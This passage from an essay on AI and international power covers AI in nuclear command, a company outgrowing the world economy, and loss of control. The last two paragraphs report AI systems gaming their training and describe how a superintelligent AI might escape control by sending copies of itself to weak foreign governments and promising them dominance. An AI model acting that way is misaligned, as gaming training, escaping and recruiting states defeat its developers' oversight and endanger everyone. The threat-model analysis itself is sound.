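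Fear of losing a deterrent could be dangerous even if the deterrent still worked. Horowitz argues that states take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are confident they can retaliate. A government that lacked this confidence might let computers decide when to launch, or give that power to local commanders. Small nuclear states have the most reason to worry, so they may be the most tempted to do this.

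### Companies and AI systems as the winners

A country with the best AI company does not necessarily control it or receive most of its profits. Davidson considers whether a company could outgrow the whole world, including its own country. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. If it then bought $1 trillion of factories and robots and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion of them after nine months, more than everyone else combined. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, partly because a government would see the danger and intervene. A great power's government could probably intervene more easily than the government of a small state whose economy depended on one company.

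The AI might also disobey the people who built it. Current systems sometimes break their developers' rules to score well in training, and a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could be impossible to stop. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the AI escaped control, it could itself become the dominant power. They argue that a race makes this more likely, because each side has less time to test its systems and more reason to accept risks. They think the United States and China would both be safer if they cooperated on safety than if either tried to win.

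A weak state might even help an AI system escape. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that the system could send copies of itself and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A poor government might accept for much the same reasons that the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés, but it could do little to make the AI keep its promise.
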